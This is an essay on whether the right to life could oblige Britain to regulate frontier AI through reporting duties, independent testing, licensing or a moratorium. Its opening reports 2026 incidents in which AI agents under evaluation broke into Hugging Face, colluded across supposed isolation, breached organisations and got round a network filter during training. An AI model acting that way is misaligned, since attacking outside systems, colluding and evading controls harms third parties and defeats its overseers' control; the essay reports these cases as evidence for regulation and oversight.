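In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. Anadolu Agency reported the same summer that Anthropic models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

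Both companies then interrupted some of their own work. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got round a network filter during training. The Press Trust of India reported that the company then said it would pause other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools.

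These events are good evidence that governments know of the risk. Since the summer of 2026, a government could hardly say that loss of control over AI agents was only a theory. Türk's office cited the Hugging Face attack as a sign that capabilities are advancing faster than safeguards. According to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, the Joint Committee's report uses the attack to show that AI systems can ignore or override instructions.

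The attacks are weaker evidence of a threat to life, since none is known to have killed anyone. An applicant would have to show how a similar failure could kill people, for example by disabling a hospital or a power grid. Türk's office mentioned disruption to critical infrastructure, and that warning would be much more useful in court if an expert witness could describe a realistic sequence of events.

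The pauses also show that a developer can identify a dangerous training run and stop it, so a government could no longer claim that a power to halt one run would be impossible to exercise. But a two-year national ban would be harder to carry out than a company's two-week pause. OpenAI chose when to stop, knew that it could start again, and did not need an inspector to check that it had complied. A state that imposed a moratorium would have to define the forbidden training, detect violations and deal with companies that wanted to continue.

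Some developers paused in 2026 when they saw danger, and a government might argue that this makes legislation unnecessary. But OpenAI decided for itself when to resume its largest run, and a company under more pressure from its investors might not have paused at all. In its cases on dangerous activities, the European Court of Human Rights required states to regulate and supervise operators rather than rely on their good sense.

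### How a government would plead the limit

Britain is a likely defendant because its courts apply the European Convention and Google DeepMind is based there. Suppose residents sue the British government, and the court accepts that the right to life applies and that ministers should have seen the danger. The government then argues that restricting frontier AI would impose an impossible or disproportionate burden.

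The state's lawyers would start with the uncertainty about how dangerous frontier AI is. Experts' estimates differ so much that some would justify a moratorium and others would hardly justify a new regulator. The lawyers could add that applicants must still prove their case, citing *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), in which the International Court of Justice said that a precautionary approach does not reverse the burden of proof.

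The residents could answer with statements by AI developers and government officials. LBC's *UK 'ill-euipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI, committee warns* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, feared that within six to twelve months AI could lead a swarm capable of taking over the entire internet. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who run rival developers, supported his essay calling for a slower pace. In 2023 Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, told the UN General Assembly that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

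Statements by chief executives and politicians about the dangers of AI make it hard for a government to claim that it had no reason to investigate. A chief executive may exaggerate the danger to make a product sound powerful, and a politician's speech is not a scientific finding. But Druzin and colleagues note that EU law, which binds France but no longer Britain, requires authorities to act once they learn of serious scientific information about possible risks from a fairly new product. Such statements may not prove that a catastrophe is likely, but they would support a duty to find out how likely it is.

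A better argument for the government is that people who agree that frontier AI is dangerous may still disagree about whether a cap on computing power would help. If the state capped the size of training runs, and within a year developers learned to train equally capable models with half the computing power, the state would have borne the burden of a rule that no longer protected anyone. The residents would do better to ask for measures that help the authorities find out what is happening, since these are useful whichever theory of the danger is right.

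The government would also point to lost profits, jobs and medicines. The narrow reading of the burden limit excludes most of these losses, though a court could still consider them when deciding what was reasonable. They count most against a general halt, because a state can exempt an existing medical tool but not drugs that future models might discover.

Rivals abroad pose a harder problem. A British halt would not stop an American or Chinese company, and it might persuade British researchers to emigrate. The courts' answer to the argument about small shares of emissions in climate cases does not apply easily to AI.

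But a duty to cooperate would avoid much of this difficulty. Druzin and colleagues cite the *MOX Plant* case (2001), in which the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that "prudence and caution" required Ireland and the United Kingdom to exchange information about the risks of a British nuclear fuel plant and devise ways to deal with them. Negotiating costs little, and the companies might not resist. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reports that technology companies told the Joint Committee they would welcome more harmonised standards worldwide. A court should not read too much into this, because it is easier to favour common standards in general than a particular rule that delays one's own product.

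Finally, the government would rely on its margin of appreciation, especially in a technical field that changes every few months. That margin would protect a choice among several serious measures much better than a failure to choose, because in *Budayeva* the European Court of Human Rights found a breach after Russia had ended up taking no measures.

The British government's own plans could also count against it. Rijo reports that the government told Parliament in July 2024 that it would seek legislation to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, and no dedicated AI Bill had appeared more than two years later. Ministers may change their minds, but they would need to explain why requirements the government once thought appropriate had become disproportionate. Similarly, Turkey could hardly call gas drainage excessive when its own regulations required it.

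### Reporting and independent testing

Suppose the residents ask for a law requiring developers to tell a regulator promptly about dangerous behaviour and security breaches, including those during training. The law would also require them to let independent experts examine each new frontier model before release.

The government could not call this impossible. Parliament can pass the law, and the AI Security Institute already tests models by agreement. The burden on the authorities would be light, since fees could cover staff costs.

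The residents would have to show that the law had a real prospect of reducing the danger. Reporting would reduce it by bringing together facts that the companies hold separately. Suppose three developers each notice an agent getting round a network filter. Each may treat this as an isolated fault and repair it. A regulator that receives all three reports can see that a common training method may be responsible, and can warn other companies. Testing is less reliable, because a model may behave well in a test and badly in use. But *Vilnes*, the case about the divers, suggests that a court will accept fairly limited evidence that a measure works if its burden is light.

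The duty has to cover training as well as release, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still under evaluation at the time.

The government's best defence would be that the voluntary scheme already provides the same protection, an argument that has little to do with the burden of restricting AI. A state may choose how it protects life, so a court might find no breach if the Institute had tested nearly every important model before release and developers had reported every serious incident. But under a voluntary scheme, a company can refuse access to the model that worries it most.

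There is perhaps a one-in-ten chance that the burden limit would defeat this duty, mostly because few people can do the work. If the regulator advertised 200 posts for testers and could fill only twenty, the government would have a real argument, at least against testing every model. If outside testing led to the theft of a dangerous model, the argument against testing would be stronger still. The government's burden argument would have almost no force if evidence showed that the Institute had asked for legal powers and ministers had refused without giving reasons, just as Russia's had almost none after it ignored the request for observation posts.

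These odds concern the burden limit alone. The residents would first have to persuade the court that Article 2 applies and that the government should have foreseen the danger. The families in *Osman* and *Kurt* failed on the second point. If the residents had an even chance of succeeding on both points together, and then a one-in-ten chance of losing on the limit, they would have a 45 per cent chance of winning, and the first two points would be a much greater obstacle than the limit.

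### A licence with power to halt a training run

A licensing law would require a developer to get permission before starting a training run above a certain size, to accept safety conditions, and to stop if the regulator ordered it. This is close to the duty Druzin and colleagues describe, and the European Court of Human Rights has long expected states to license dangerous activities.

A power to halt training costs little until the regulator uses it. Suppose a country has twenty large training projects under way, and halting one for a month costs its developer £100 million. Halting one project for one month each year would cost developers £200 million over two years. Halting all twenty for the full two years would cost £48 billion, or 240 times as much. A licence also lets the authorities act on evidence about a particular system, so the burden can vary with the danger, as the Court required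 in *Kurt*.

The residents could rely on the incidents of 2026. An agent in a training run might attack an outside company, and the developer's staff might report it to the government. Without a licensing law, officials may then only be able to ask the developer to stop. A state that ignored such warnings and passed no law could hardly plead that its officials lacked the power to act.

Still, a court could reject the licence without rejecting every power to intervene. A law could let a regulator issue an emergency order against a dangerous run without requiring permission for all the others. This would need fewer officials and delay fewer projects than a licence. The government could argue that it gave most of the protection for much less effort, and a court that leaves the choice of means to the state would probably accept that. The residents could reply that an emergency order works only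 if the regulator knows about the run in time, and that a licence ensures it knows in advance. A strict reporting duty would partly meet that objection.

A British licence would also remove only a small part of the danger if most of it arises while developers train models abroad, where the licence would not apply. The government could then more easily argue that the effort is disproportionate.

Together, these points suggest about a 40% chance that the limit would defeat a full licensing duty, and about a 20% chance that it would defeat a bare duty to have some effective power to stop a dangerous run. These figures are rougher than the estimate for reporting and testing, because the Court has usually criticised states for failing to supervise activities they already allowed, and has rarely had to say what kind of licensing a new industry requires.

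The most important development that could change the odds is the spread of licensing laws among comparable states, because judges in Strasbourg and The Hague have relied on broad international agreement when deciding what a state owes. If ten European countries licensed large training runs without serious damage to their industries, an eleventh would find it hard to argue that it could not do the same. An incident in which officials knew of a dangerous run but had no authority to stop it would also weaken the government's case. Firm evidence that developers had moved their training to another country because of a licence, rather than merely warned that they might, would help the government considerably.

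### A two-year moratorium

A two-year moratorium would forbid anyone in the country to train a model more capable than those that already exist. The government could use all of its arguments against a duty to impose one. It could add that nobody knows whether two years would be long enough to make the next models safe, or whether the state could verify compliance.

The cost would also be far greater than any that a court has imposed in the right-to-life cases. If a one-year halt cost Britain £100 billion, as assumed earlier, and a two-year halt cost twice as much, the two-year moratorium would have to remove about a 1-in-700 chance that everyone in the country would die to justify its cost. Experts who consider the danger high might say it would do so, but only if developers abroad stopped too.

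Even if the judges accepted a high estimate of the risk, they would ask what the state had already done. A government that had passed no reporting, testing or licensing law would look careless, but the natural remedy would be to order those measures. To win a general halt, the residents would have to show that nothing less would be adequate, which is difficult to prove while nobody has tried the lighter measures.

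Two of the residents' arguments are stronger than their chances of winning suggest. The harm they fear is irreversible, whereas an unnecessary moratorium would only cost money and cause delay. The moratorium is also temporary, and a state could lift it early if researchers found reliable safeguards. These arguments may well persuade a parliament, which is free to guard against an unlikely disaster even if nobody can prove it has a duty to, but a court would have to find that the state had that duty.

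The ban proposed by the Joint Committee is easier to defend than a general moratorium because it is narrower. It would apply to systems that risk very serious harm, such as those that could escape human control, rather than to every model slightly more capable than the last. If tests showed that a particular system could escape human control, the burden of forbidding it would fall on one developer, and the danger would no longer be speculative. A government that let such a project continue could seldom rely on the limit.

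The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which Britain has signed but not ratified, imposes a lighter duty on its parties to assess whether they need a moratorium or ban on certain uses of AI. Druzin and colleagues cite this provision only in a footnote. The provision covers uses of AI, not the training of models, and a state can make the assessment and then decide against a ban. But the burden of assessing is small, and a court could use the provision as a model for ordering ministers to consider a moratorium, publish their reasons and review them when new evidence appeared. English judges already strike down policies when officials have failed to consider an obvious risk, as they did in the care homes case.

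Mondaq's account of the Joint Committee's report mentions a proposal for stronger action, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, introduced by a member of Parliament who holds no government office. Judges will be especially reluctant to hold that the right to life requires such a law while elected members are still debating it.

There is therefore about a 95% chance that the limit would defeat a duty to impose a two-year moratorium. That estimate is a judgment about the present evidence, and two developments could change it sharply. The government's own scientists might conclude that the next generation of models had a substantial chance of causing mass deaths and that no test or safeguard could reduce it. The states that host the leading developers might also agree to halt together, with inspectors able to check compliance, which would remove the argument about rivals. If both happened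 and one government then refused to take part, the chance that the limit would defeat the duty might be close to 50%. The scientific finding alone would matter less, because a court would still want to know what one country's halt could achieve.
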